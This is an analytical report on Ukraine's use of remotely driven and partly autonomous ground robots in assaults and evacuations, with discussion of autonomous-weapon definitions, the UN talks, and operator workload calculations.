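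Loose vocabulary adds to the confusion. The Ukrainian military uses "autonomous systems" interchangeably with "unmanned systems", according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. *Ukraine Deploys AI-Enabled Robotic Assault on Kinburn Spit* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, shows the same problem. The naval drone that landed an armed robot on the Russian-held spit was "AI-enabled", but a person operated the robot remotely.

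### The assault near Lyptsi

In December 2024 the 13th Khartiia Brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without sending infantry. Its commander gave the units a week to organise the assault. They rehearsed it three times and moved the machines to their starting points 48 hours ahead, according to The Counteroffensive's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025), which draws on interviews with officers. The attack took an hour or two.

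Some of the ground robots carried machine guns, and others laid or cleared mines. The rest carried explosives and detonated at their targets. *All-robot assault opens new chapter in front-line warfare* (Macdonald and Sivorka, 2025) describes a four-wheeled robot driving through mud to a Russian bunker and exploding there. Overhead, large drones dropped munitions, FPV drones attacked, and reconnaissance drones filmed.

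A separate person controlled each machine. These operators sat in different places, watched the same video and timed their actions by hand. The machines did not communicate with each other, according to an essay by the former US general David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, which the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarised. CSIS also found that people steered the robots manually from a distance. An officer with the call sign "Mathematician" told The Counteroffensive that fewer than 100 soldiers took part and launched around 30 drones. The officer may have been Lava's Andrii Kopach, who uses the same call sign.

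One account, Boyer's (2025) *Ukraine's Uncrewed Air and Ground Systems Teaming Marks a Watershed Moment*, an analysis for the US Army, lists AI-assisted targeting among the brigade's preparations. Boyer cites the CSIS report for this, but that report's passage on the assault mentions only manual control. Boyer's account is therefore weak evidence that software picked any targets near Lyptsi.

The brigade says the assault destroyed Russian positions and that infantry then moved in and secured the ground. It also says the Russians fired mortars and sent FPV drones at its robots but destroyed none of them. Mud was a bigger problem than the Russian attacks. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Conducts the First-Ever Assault Done Exclusively with Drones* quotes a sergeant as saying that one explosive robot got stuck on its way to the target and a machine-gun robot got stuck on its way back.

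Accounts differ on the details. Boyer counts more than 50 machines and dates the start of planning to July 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a week's notice unless the earlier months were spent on general preparation. He treats both stuck robots as lost, while The Counteroffensive mentions only one, which the brigade recovered. The claimed 140 to 150 Russian casualties, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine military deploys dozens of ground robots, UAVs, FPV drones*, cover the brigade's whole sector since early December and include the wounded.

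Nearly all of this comes from the brigade's officers and video, and outside analysts mostly relied on the same material. The most credible part is the officers' statement that the robots were remotely controlled, since a unit that advertises its technology would gain from claiming that its robots had fought by themselves.

### The building in Kupiansk

Lava's own attack without infantry took place in February 2026 in Kupiansk, in the east of the Kharkiv region. Khartiia published its video of the attack on 1 May. By then Kopach had already described an operation in the city to The New York Times, for Varenikova's *Killer robots are coming, and the battlefield will never look the same*. The two accounts almost certainly describe the same attack, since both involve the same corps, the same month and an exploding ammunition store.

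Russian soldiers had occupied a school with thick walls, Kopach said. They used it to store ammunition and as a base for a drone team, and had covered every window with nets to keep Ukrainian drones out. Lava's robots set off in the middle of the night in a snowstorm, which protected them from Russian drones. One carried rockets with thermobaric warheads, which are especially destructive in closed spaces. It fired at the school and drove the soldiers back from the windows. Two others, loaded with explosives, then drove up to or into the building and detonated. One of the robots on the mission carried more than 225 kg. The ammunition blew up and the building collapsed.

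The drivers and pilots worked from a city far from the front, and relays carried the video and their commands. No account mentions software that steered the robots or selected targets. Khartiia's spokesman, Volodymyr Dehtyarov, told Varenikova that there was "nothing fundamentally new" in the technology and that the change was in the tactics.

The death toll comes only from the unit. Militarnyi's *Lava Regiment Carried Out Fully Robotized Operation to Eliminate Russian Forces* gives ten killed, citing the corps' press service, and Khomenko's *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video* gives around ten. Kopach said at least nine soldiers were inside when the building fell. These numbers are compatible, but no soldiers were at the scene to search the ruins, so the unit presumably relied on drone footage or on intelligence about who had been inside. The accounts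 also disagree about the building, which is a house in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian forces use robots to kill Russian troops in Kupiansk* (2026).

According to Kopach, one soldier crawled out of the ruins and an explosive drone killed him. The laws of war forbid attacks on soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. Kopach's published account doesn't include the man's condition or whether he still had a weapon, so it isn't enough to determine whether the attack was lawful. Someone had to judge that through a drone's camera, probably in seconds, and software that chose its own targets would have to make the same judgement.

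### The capture Zelensky announced

On 13 April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had taken an enemy position "exclusively by unmanned platforms" for the first time in the war. Varenikova links his claim to an assault in the Kharkiv region in summer 2025, led by Mykola Zinkevych. The 3rd Assault Brigade had already announced that assault on 9 July 2025, according to NV's *Ukrainian brigade stages first-ever successful robot-only offensive* (2025).

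In that assault, operators remotely drove robots carrying about 30 kg of explosives each towards a Russian trench. A drone dropped a bomb to clear the way, then one robot drove in and exploded while the operators held the others back. A cardboard sign with a message of surrender then appeared above the trench, and two soldiers walked to the Ukrainian lines. The surrender worked because the people watching the video could read the sign and keep the remaining robots away.

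Varenikova reports that after robots clear a trench, soldiers must move in to hold it, or at least go there to change batteries, and that most of the robots last about 24 hours. Zinkevych's unit, NC13, says it once held a position for 45 days with a single machine-gun robot (Tucha, 2026, *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*). If that robot needed a fresh battery every day, either it drove back or someone went to it dozens of times.

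NC13 also reports more than 60 assaults and special operations with robots in nine months, along with 103 sabotage missions behind Russian lines. It claims to have saved 6,000 lives, counting the soldiers it would otherwise have sent. For example, Zinkevych says two explosive robots can destroy a dugout that would take up to eight soldiers to clear. Most of the 6,000 would presumably have survived, so the robots prevented fewer deaths than the figure suggests.

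Attacks like these are still a small part of what ground robots do. Varenikova attributes more than 9,000 missions in March 2026 to armed robots, but the Defence Ministry's total for that month also includes supply runs.

In April 2026, RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* warned against reading too much into the capture. People still operated most ground robots remotely, and the software on them handled tasks such as highlighting enemy positions rather than driving. Lava's supply run six months later is evidence that the driving has since improved, but it required no decision to fire and so provides no evidence about firing.

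### How much of an attack software already does

CSIS based its report on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It concluded that decisions to attack "remain squarely in the human domain" and that operators could override the software. No system in general use found, selected and attacked targets entirely by itself.

Software did carry out parts of the process. With a widely used module called VGI-9, a pilot flies an FPV drone to the area, chooses a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it. The drone then steers itself into the target, even if jamming cuts the link or the vehicle is moving at up to 80 km/h. Interviewees told CSIS that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%, which explains why units want more of it.

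One claim contradicts the finding that people always decided whether to fire. In June 2026 Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* relayed a New Scientist report about ten quadcopters sent towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier. According to the drone manufacturer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the quadcopters were instructed to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers with no person choosing the targets.

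If this is true, software had already killed people on its own before CSIS published its report. But Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the claim as unconfirmed in August. Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter, because he is building an autonomous drone battery and wants Ukraine to relax its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. The one-off test used aerial drones, and neither article describes a ground robot choosing whom to kill.

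CSIS's finding was 21 months old by December 2026, but newer accounts of ground robots are consistent with it. In their March 2026 essay, Petraeus and Flanagan wrote that thousands of drones had AI-assisted targeting, among millions that people controlled remotely.

### DARPA's test at Fort Knox

Unlike Lava's supply robot, DARPA's four RACER vehicles had software that also looked for targets in the simulated attack at Fort Knox on 15 October 2026. US European Command had asked for the experiment to learn whether robots could drive ahead of American troops and find enemy forces.

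An operator received satellite images of a simulated threat and sent the vehicles to investigate, according to *美國防部測試人機協作戰車 AI偵測目標人類握攻擊權* (2026) from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. The lead vehicle detected a possible target by itself, stopped and waited. Two others moved up in support. Campbell and Slayton reported that the operator could review the vehicles' findings and decide whether to launch an explosive drone. A simulated rocket controlled by a person then hit a target about 270 metres away.

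DARPA's Jason Gregory said the vehicles do all the moving and detecting themselves but don't fire until a person gives the order. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* also reports that a human operator "has to approve any type of engagement".

Approval is a safeguard only if the operator can tell whether the software is right. An operator with a clear picture and a minute to study it can reject a tractor that the software has mistaken for a tank, but one with a blurred picture and three seconds will probably trust the machine. The accounts of the test don't include how often the software raised false alarms or how long the operator had to decide, and a single simulated target on a training range couldn't show how well operator approval would work under fire.

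### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. The Federation of American Scientists quoted this wording from the department's 2012 directive, and Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the 2023 version kept it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, uses a similar definition but emphasizes what the user knows. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape of a tank. The user therefore doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

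On the reported facts, Lava's supply robot meets neither definition. It was not a weapon, and its software selected a path, not a target. Driving 93% of the route by itself doesn't change this, because steering is not part of either definition.

| Case | Who steered | Who chose what to attack | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptsi, December 2024 | operators | operators | no |
| Kharkiv region, summer 2025 | operators | operators | no |
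| Kupiansk, February 2026 | operators | operators | no |
| Lava's supply run, October 2026 | mostly software | nobody; no reported weapon | no |
| DARPA test, October 2026 | software | software detected, a person decided | no |
| Quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 (unconfirmed) | software | software | yes, if the claim is true |

Because the American definition of an autonomous weapon uses the word "can", it includes a robot that is able to attack without approval, even if its crew always chooses to approve each shot. The DARPA vehicles fall outside the definition only if they can't fire without an order.

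These definitions don't settle the law. The American directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (Department of Defense, 2023), is a department's internal policy. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons and applies to the Pentagon organisations it lists. Human Rights Watch pointed out that it doesn't bind the CIA, and it doesn't bind Ukraine either. Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon when CSIS reported in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), countries have no shared definition.

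The American wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary until 3 September to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition should cover not just the drone that delivers the explosive but also the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Lava's driving software does none of these things, so it would fall outside even this broader definition. Just Security, an American law and policy site, preferred tighter definitions to a complete overhaul.

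### Adding a weapon to the driving software

The software that drives a robot carrying water to a trench can also drive one carrying a machine gun. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies build AI functions as separate modules that fit many machines, including gun turrets on ground robots. A workshop could therefore put a driving module and a target-recognition module on the same vehicle. 24 Канал reported that Lava plans to extend its technology to combat tasks, and Militarnyi had mentioned plans for "autonomous combat systems" in May. Neither article explains who would decide to fire.

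The usual reply is that engineers and lawmakers can decide who controls the use of force separately from how the robot moves. Gregory called the separation of movement from weapons control the core principle of the DARPA test. Engineers can build this separation into the hardware by leaving the driving computer unconnected to the trigger and making the gun fire only on a coded command from the operator's console. An army can then forbid anyone to connect the driving computer to the trigger.

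This reply works well for a robot with a gun but less well for one that blows itself up, because driving to the target is most of the attack. Suppose Lava had used its software in Kupiansk. An operator picks the school on a map, and the robot drives 10 km to it at 5 km/h, so it explodes two hours after the decision. A person has still chosen the target, so the robot isn't an autonomous weapon under either definition as long as it can explode only there. But if the link fails on the way, nobody can call the robot off, even if the soldiers surrender or civilians take shelter in the building. If the robot loses track of its position, it could destroy the wrong building.

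The crew could require the robot to stop 200 metres short and wait for a final command. That would restore human control, but the robot would need a working link close to the Russians, where jamming is likely to be strong.

Units want software to steer a robot when jamming cuts its link to the operator, and the same argument can be made for letting software fire an armed robot's gun. Petraeus and Flanagan expect "autonomy from launch", in which groups of machines manoeuvre and strike within a commander's limits even when they have no contact with people. If they are right, driving and firing will stay separate only where armies insist on it despite some military disadvantage. Ukraine's current rules require this separation, but they are much easier to change than a treaty.

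### The UN talks after November 2026

No such treaty exists yet. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. Its seventh review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, was a chance to start negotiating binding rules.

Midway through, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for one. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and later refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. He also blames the United States in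 the title.

The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. An expert group will work on the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should have legal force, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Russia can use the consensus rule again then. Until states agree on something stronger, the general laws of war and Ukraine's own rules limit an armed version of Lava's robot.

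## The next aims: evacuating the wounded and one operator for several robots

When the Lava regiment announced its October supply run, battalion commander Andrii Kopach said he wants one person to supervise several ground robots at once, and he called evacuating the wounded the next stage. According to Objectiv, he expects soldiers to complete far more trips once such robots are widely used.

The plan for one operator to run several robots depends on Kopach's idea that the operator becomes a dispatcher, who watches a robot's progress and intervenes only where necessary instead of steering all the time. That should leave time for other robots, but how much depends on how often each one needs help and for how long.

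### Fan-out

Researchers call the number of robots one person can handle at once the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from neglect time (NT) and interaction time (IT). Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long the operator then spends dealing with it.

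FO = (NT + IT) / IT

If a robot drives for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the fan-out is 10, because the operator can help nine other robots while the first one drives. In remote driving, neglect time is almost zero and the fan-out is 1.

Lava's operator drove 7% of the route. If that also took 7% of the time, one operator could handle 100/7, or about 14 robots. This is a ceiling, since it assumes that no two robots need help at the same time.

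Two robots can need help at the same moment. Suppose each of three robots needs it 7% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that none needs help is 0.93³, or 80.4%, and the chance that exactly one does is 3 × 0.07 × 0.93², or 18.2%. Two or more robots need the operator at once the remaining 1.4% of the time. With five robots, this rises to 4.2%.

The problem is bigger than these percentages suggest. On a two-hour run, 7% of the time is just over eight minutes. If three robots leave together and each needs one takeover of that length at a random point, at least two takeovers overlap in 39% of launches. The second robot then stands still in the kill zone for about four minutes on average.

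| Robots per operator | Operator's time spent steering | Time when two or more need help | Launches in which takeovers overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 3 | 21% | 1.4% | 39% |
| 5 | 35% | 4.2% | 83% |
| 14 | 98% | 26% | practically all |

A crew can prevent some of these clashes by sending the robots out ten minutes apart, so that they reach a known difficulty, such as a patch of dense vegetation, one after another. Staggered departures don't help with a crater that appeared after the scan.

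### Why the real number is lower

The ceiling of 14 holds only if the operator's share of the time equals the operator's share of the distance. In the earlier example of a single takeover, the operator needed 18 minutes for the 1.4 km. The software needs 112 minutes for the rest of the route at 10 km/h, so the fan-out is about 7. With fourteen short takeovers instead of one, the fan-out falls below 5.

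Kopach's later figure for typical routes, an average autonomous share of 20–30%, is a much bigger obstacle. If he meant distance, and distance is again a fair proxy for time, the operator is busy for 70–80% of a run. The fan-out is then 1.25 to 1.4, so one person couldn't properly supervise even two robots. For now, the plan would work only on routes that suit the software as well as the October one did.

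A high fan-out isn't always a good sign either. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time. If Lava's software drove at 5 km/h instead of 10, the fan-out would rise from 7 to more than 13, but the robots would spend nearly twice as long exposed to drones.

The formula also doesn't specify what counts as interaction. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divide interaction into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part when a person handled several robots. The first two parts take longer as the number of robots grows, so each extra robot increases the time the operator needs to help any of the others.

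Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or stopped making progress. The results were consistently too high. Recordings showed that people redirected robots early when they saw a dead end coming, and that they often didn't trust a robot to solve small problems by itself. So the researchers measured "activity time" instead, which is the time a robot keeps working between commands.

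In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tested the role of trust directly by separating how long a robot can manage by itself from how long its operator believes it can. The two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can handle, both overestimated it, and the new model was more accurate. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, and the number people actually manage falls further below that limit as the gap between ability and belief widens.

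For example, suppose Lava's operator checks each robot for one minute in every ten as a precaution. Over 112 minutes of autonomous driving, that adds 11 minutes to the 18 spent on the takeover. The fan-out drops from 7 to about 4.5, even though the software performs just as well, because each robot takes more of the operator's time. Such caution would be reasonable at the front, where a mistake can mean losing the robot and its load.

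The regiment also wants operators to use the time saved on steering to watch for mines and FPV drones. This conflicts with the plan to have one operator handle several robots, because an operator watching through one robot's camera isn't free to help another.

Some problems also affect several robots at once. A jammer can cut the links to all the robots in an area, and a wreck on a narrow track stops every robot following the same scan. If all the 7% came from causes like these, three robots would need help together 7% of the time, five times as often as if their problems were independent. If the cause is jamming, the operator can't help any of them until the link returns.

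Better controls may recover some of the lost capacity. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) reports an experiment in which people watched self-driving ground and aerial vehicles for rare hazards. In questionnaires measuring awareness and workload, alerts that people could feel, with or without a visual alert, produced better awareness than visual alerts alone and did not increase workload. A vibrating controller could help a dispatcher with several screens if software on the robot recognises the hazard and the link carries the alert.

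Operators also differ. Gaze patterns varied from person to person in the user study for *Attune* (2026), a tool that tracks where robot operators look and helps them explain why. The number of robots that a regiment's best operator can manage safely may be too high for others.

Published figures range from one person for 12 to 16 robots to two or three people for a single robot. Ukrainian evacuations are closer to the second figure. In ArmyInform's *They set it on fire, but it kept going* (2025), a squad leader in Ukraine's First Separate Medical Battalion said that six people run its evacuation robot, the MAUL, although three would be enough. The robot replaces an evacuation vehicle that has a crew of four, so it doesn't save labour at present, but it keeps those four people out of the kill zone.

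### A 64 km rescue by remote driving

Operation GVER, the medical battalion's best-known rescue, shows what evacuation software would have to match. The battalion reported the rescue on 3 November 2025. A Ukrainian soldier with a shattered foot was stranded in a Russian-held settlement. He had a tourniquet on his leg for 33 days, and aerial drones brought him food and water.

Six attempts to evacuate the wounded soldier failed, with the loss of six robots, four of which belonged to neighbouring units, according to Haladei (2025) in *Ground drone evacuates wounded soldier despite mine blast and UAV strike*. For the seventh attempt, the battalion sent a MAUL, a diesel-powered robot built on a quad-bike base, with an armoured capsule for one casualty. Operators guided it from a control station, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trapped for 33 days in occupied zone, wounded Ukrainian soldier rescued*.

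On the way out, the robot hit an anti-personnel mine, which damaged a wheel, but the operators kept driving. The soldier climbed into the capsule. On the way back, a Russian drone dropped a munition on the robot, but the armour protected him. The robot travelled 64 km in 5 hours and 58 minutes, including 37 km on the damaged wheel.

If the robot returned the way it came, the settlement was 32 km from the start, and the mine went off after 27 km, 5 km short of the settlement. *Robot rescue*, in the British Army's Soldier magazine, places the blast about halfway to the soldier and the soldier around 30 km behind Russian lines. Neither detail fits the battalion's distances well. The robot had to start on the Ukrainian side, so 30 km is more likely the length of the drive than the depth behind the lines.

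The reported average speed of 13 km/h doesn't match the total time either, because 64 km in just under six hours is 10.7 km/h. The battalion may have counted only the time the robot was moving. In that case, the robot stood still for about an hour, perhaps while the soldier got in or the crew waited for drones to leave.

The soldier survived but lost the limb. Zelensky decorated 12 members of the battalion. The President of Ukraine's *President Awarded State Honors to the Servicemen* (2025) lists them by name. The details of the drive come from the battalion, which published only highlights of its video and did not disclose the location.

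In a similar rescue later that month, the battalion fetched two casualties one after the other, covering 84 km in nearly seven hours, according to UNITED24 Media's *Skittles*. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) describes another 64 km route, on which the 53rd Mechanized Brigade had made eight attempts before the joint operation succeeded. These cases show that crews were prepared to lose many robots to save one person, but not how often evacuations succeed, because units choose which rescues to publicise.

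### What a casualty adds to a cargo run

A wounded person can't withstand the jolts that a box of ammunition can. Suppose a robot without suspension crosses wavy ground that rises and falls 5 cm from its average level, with crests 2 metres apart. The strongest vertical acceleration is A(2πv/λ)², where A is the crests' height above the average level, λ is the distance between them and v is the robot's speed. At 5 km/h, this is about a tenth of gravity. At 10 km/h it is four times as high, and at 20 km/h it exceeds gravity, so a patient who isn't strapped down would leave the stretcher at every crest.

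Lava's operator can set the robot's speed on individual sections, which would help here. But some patients don't have time for a slow drive. A tourniquet stops bleeding by cutting off the limb's blood supply, and the risk of permanent damage to the limb rises after about two hours. At 10 km/h, a 20 km drive back takes two hours, not counting the robot's journey out to the patient.

Treating wounded soldiers before a robot evacuates them can give them more time to reach further care. ArmyInform's *Rescue of Private "Spartak"* (2026) reports that when a soldier with the call sign Spartak stepped on a mine, his comrades packed his wounds while a medic advised them remotely, and a robot then carried him out. *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* (Vivdych, 2026) describes a soldier who needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 km to safer ground.

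Nobody on the robot can treat a patient who starts bleeding again. An operator might notice through a camera and microphone in the capsule, but the continuous video link would use up the bandwidth that autonomous driving saves. A sensor for pulse and blood oxygen would need much less bandwidth, since its readings fit into the short messages that report the robot's position.

Patients can also block the robot's camera by moving. *Blind evacuation* (ArmyInform, 2025) describes an evacuation by the 79th Air Assault Brigade in which two severely wounded infantrymen did this when they tried to sit up. The operator steered using another drone's camera. Driving software that relied on the blocked camera could probably only have stopped the robot.

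A breakdown is far more serious when the robot is carrying a patient, because someone has to go and get them, while a load of water can be abandoned. Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline* describes an evacuation planned to cover 29 km each way. The crew spotted a Russian drone and drove as fast as possible, but an FPV drone hit the robot after about 4 km. The armoured capsule protected the wounded man, and soldiers from a neighbouring unit had to fetch him from the wreck.

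Wrong turns matter more for the same reason, since an evacuation robot that takes the wrong fork may hand the Russians a prisoner.

Armour and backup control channels reduce some of these dangers. The Muraha CaseEvak, a remotely driven evacuation robot, has an armoured capsule and several backup channels (24 Канал, July 2026). *Its task is not cargo. Its task is people* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that soldiers of the K-2 brigade walked the entire route to protect a robot carrying wounded civilians. This presumably made the patients safer, but it exposed the soldiers to the danger that robots are supposed to keep people out of.

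### Would software make evacuation safer?

The case for autonomous driving is strongest where the connection is bad. *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, from the American think tank CEPA, quotes a soldier named Eugene on an evacuation along an ordinary road inside the kill zone. According to the version in Asia Times, the robot lost its Starlink connection every five metres, which stretched the trip to two and a half hours. Starlink is hard to jam directly, but Eugene said the terminal needs GPS to find its position, so heavy jamming can still cut the connection. He thought 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

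Software that kept steering during the dropouts would have shortened that trip and the patient's exposure to drones. The benefit depends on where the software needs an operator. Suppose the link fails along a random 1 km of a 20 km return route. A remotely driven robot stops there every time unless the crew has programmed it to do otherwise. On a run like Lava's, the software keeps driving unless that stretch overlaps the 1.4 km where it needs the operator, which happens about one time in eight.

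The odds are much worse on a route closer to Kopach's average. If the software can drive only one 5 km section and the operator has to drive the rest, the robot gets past the dead stretch about one time in five. That is still better than a remotely driven robot would do, but few crews would choose those odds for a patient who could wait for a better link.

For some patients, waiting is more dangerous than being evacuated by a robot that might stall. The soldier in Operation GVER had already spent 33 days behind Russian lines, and six robots had failed to bring him back. A system with a one-in-eight chance of stalling might well have been his best option. Such a system should be judged against the other ways of reaching the patient at that moment, including sending people on foot, rather than against a perfect robot.

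Kopach's argument about more trips is weaker for evacuation than for supplies. It holds if operators are scarce, but in the published rescues, units more often ran out of working robots. One mission needed four, according to *Four ground robots for one evacuation* (Murdoch, 2026), which also describes Russian FPV drone and artillery attacks on evacuation robots. Better steering doesn't stop these attacks. In August a soldier named Chornovol told RBC-Ukraine that robots couldn't fully replace fast armoured vehicles for evacuating the wounded.

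The two plans also conflict. A dispatcher with five robots can let a load of water wait for eight minutes, but not a patient who is losing blood, so an evacuation needs its own operator, at least while the patient is aboard. But having each operator supervise several supply robots could free people for evacuations. Running nine supply robots with three operators instead of nine would free six people, as many as now run a single MAUL.

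A cautious way to start would be to let the software drive the empty robot out to the casualty and have an operator drive it back remotely. A failure on the way out would delay the evacuation and might lose the robot, but it wouldn't strand a patient. If the robot maps the route on the way out, the software could use that map to take over if the operator's link fails on the return. Neither Lava nor the reports on its plans mention such an arrangement.

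The robot would still need at least an occasional link for new orders. *Ground Robotic Complex Saves Life of 77th Air Assault Brigade Soldier* (2025) describes a robot that was delivering supplies near Kupiansk in 2025 when FPV drones hit a pickup carrying soldiers of the brigade. After the robot finished its delivery, the crew redirected it to the site, where it picked up a critically wounded soldier. The crew could not have redirected a robot that was following its route without a link.

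### No autonomous evacuation reported yet

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a ground robot carrying a casualty with software doing most of the steering. On 29 November, UNITED24 Media still described evacuation as a possible use, for which soldiers believed Lava's technology could be valuable. A unit may have tried such an evacuation in secret, as Tencore says was the case with its first combat mission.

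Ukrinform's *Evacuation Under Fire* describes the closest case on the ground, a robot that set off on an evacuation in Vovchansk along a pre-programmed route. A pilot named Serhii was in control, and the article doesn't distinguish his steering from the software's.

In October 2026 a large Ukrainian drone called Stargate flew almost 30 km to evacuate a wounded soldier, and the same distance back. Russian forces tried to jam its satellite positioning, but AI-based navigation and the skill of its pilots allowed it to complete the flight without it, h.ua reported. By November the regiment that flies Stargate had completed its sixth such mission. Navigation is easier for a flying drone than for Lava's ground robot because there is no mud, craters or fallen trees in the way, but a failure in flight is more likely to kill the patient than a stall on a track.

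Russia has announced a ground robot for the same purpose. Lenta.ru's *В России разработали НРТК для автоматической эвакуации раненых* (2026) relays a military television programme's claim that a new version of the Kurier robot will evacuate the wounded "automatically". The robot has room for two people, a winch that can pull a casualty aboard without help, and an internal screen showing its camera feed. The article explains the winch but not how the robot would steer itself, and it doesn't report a rescue.
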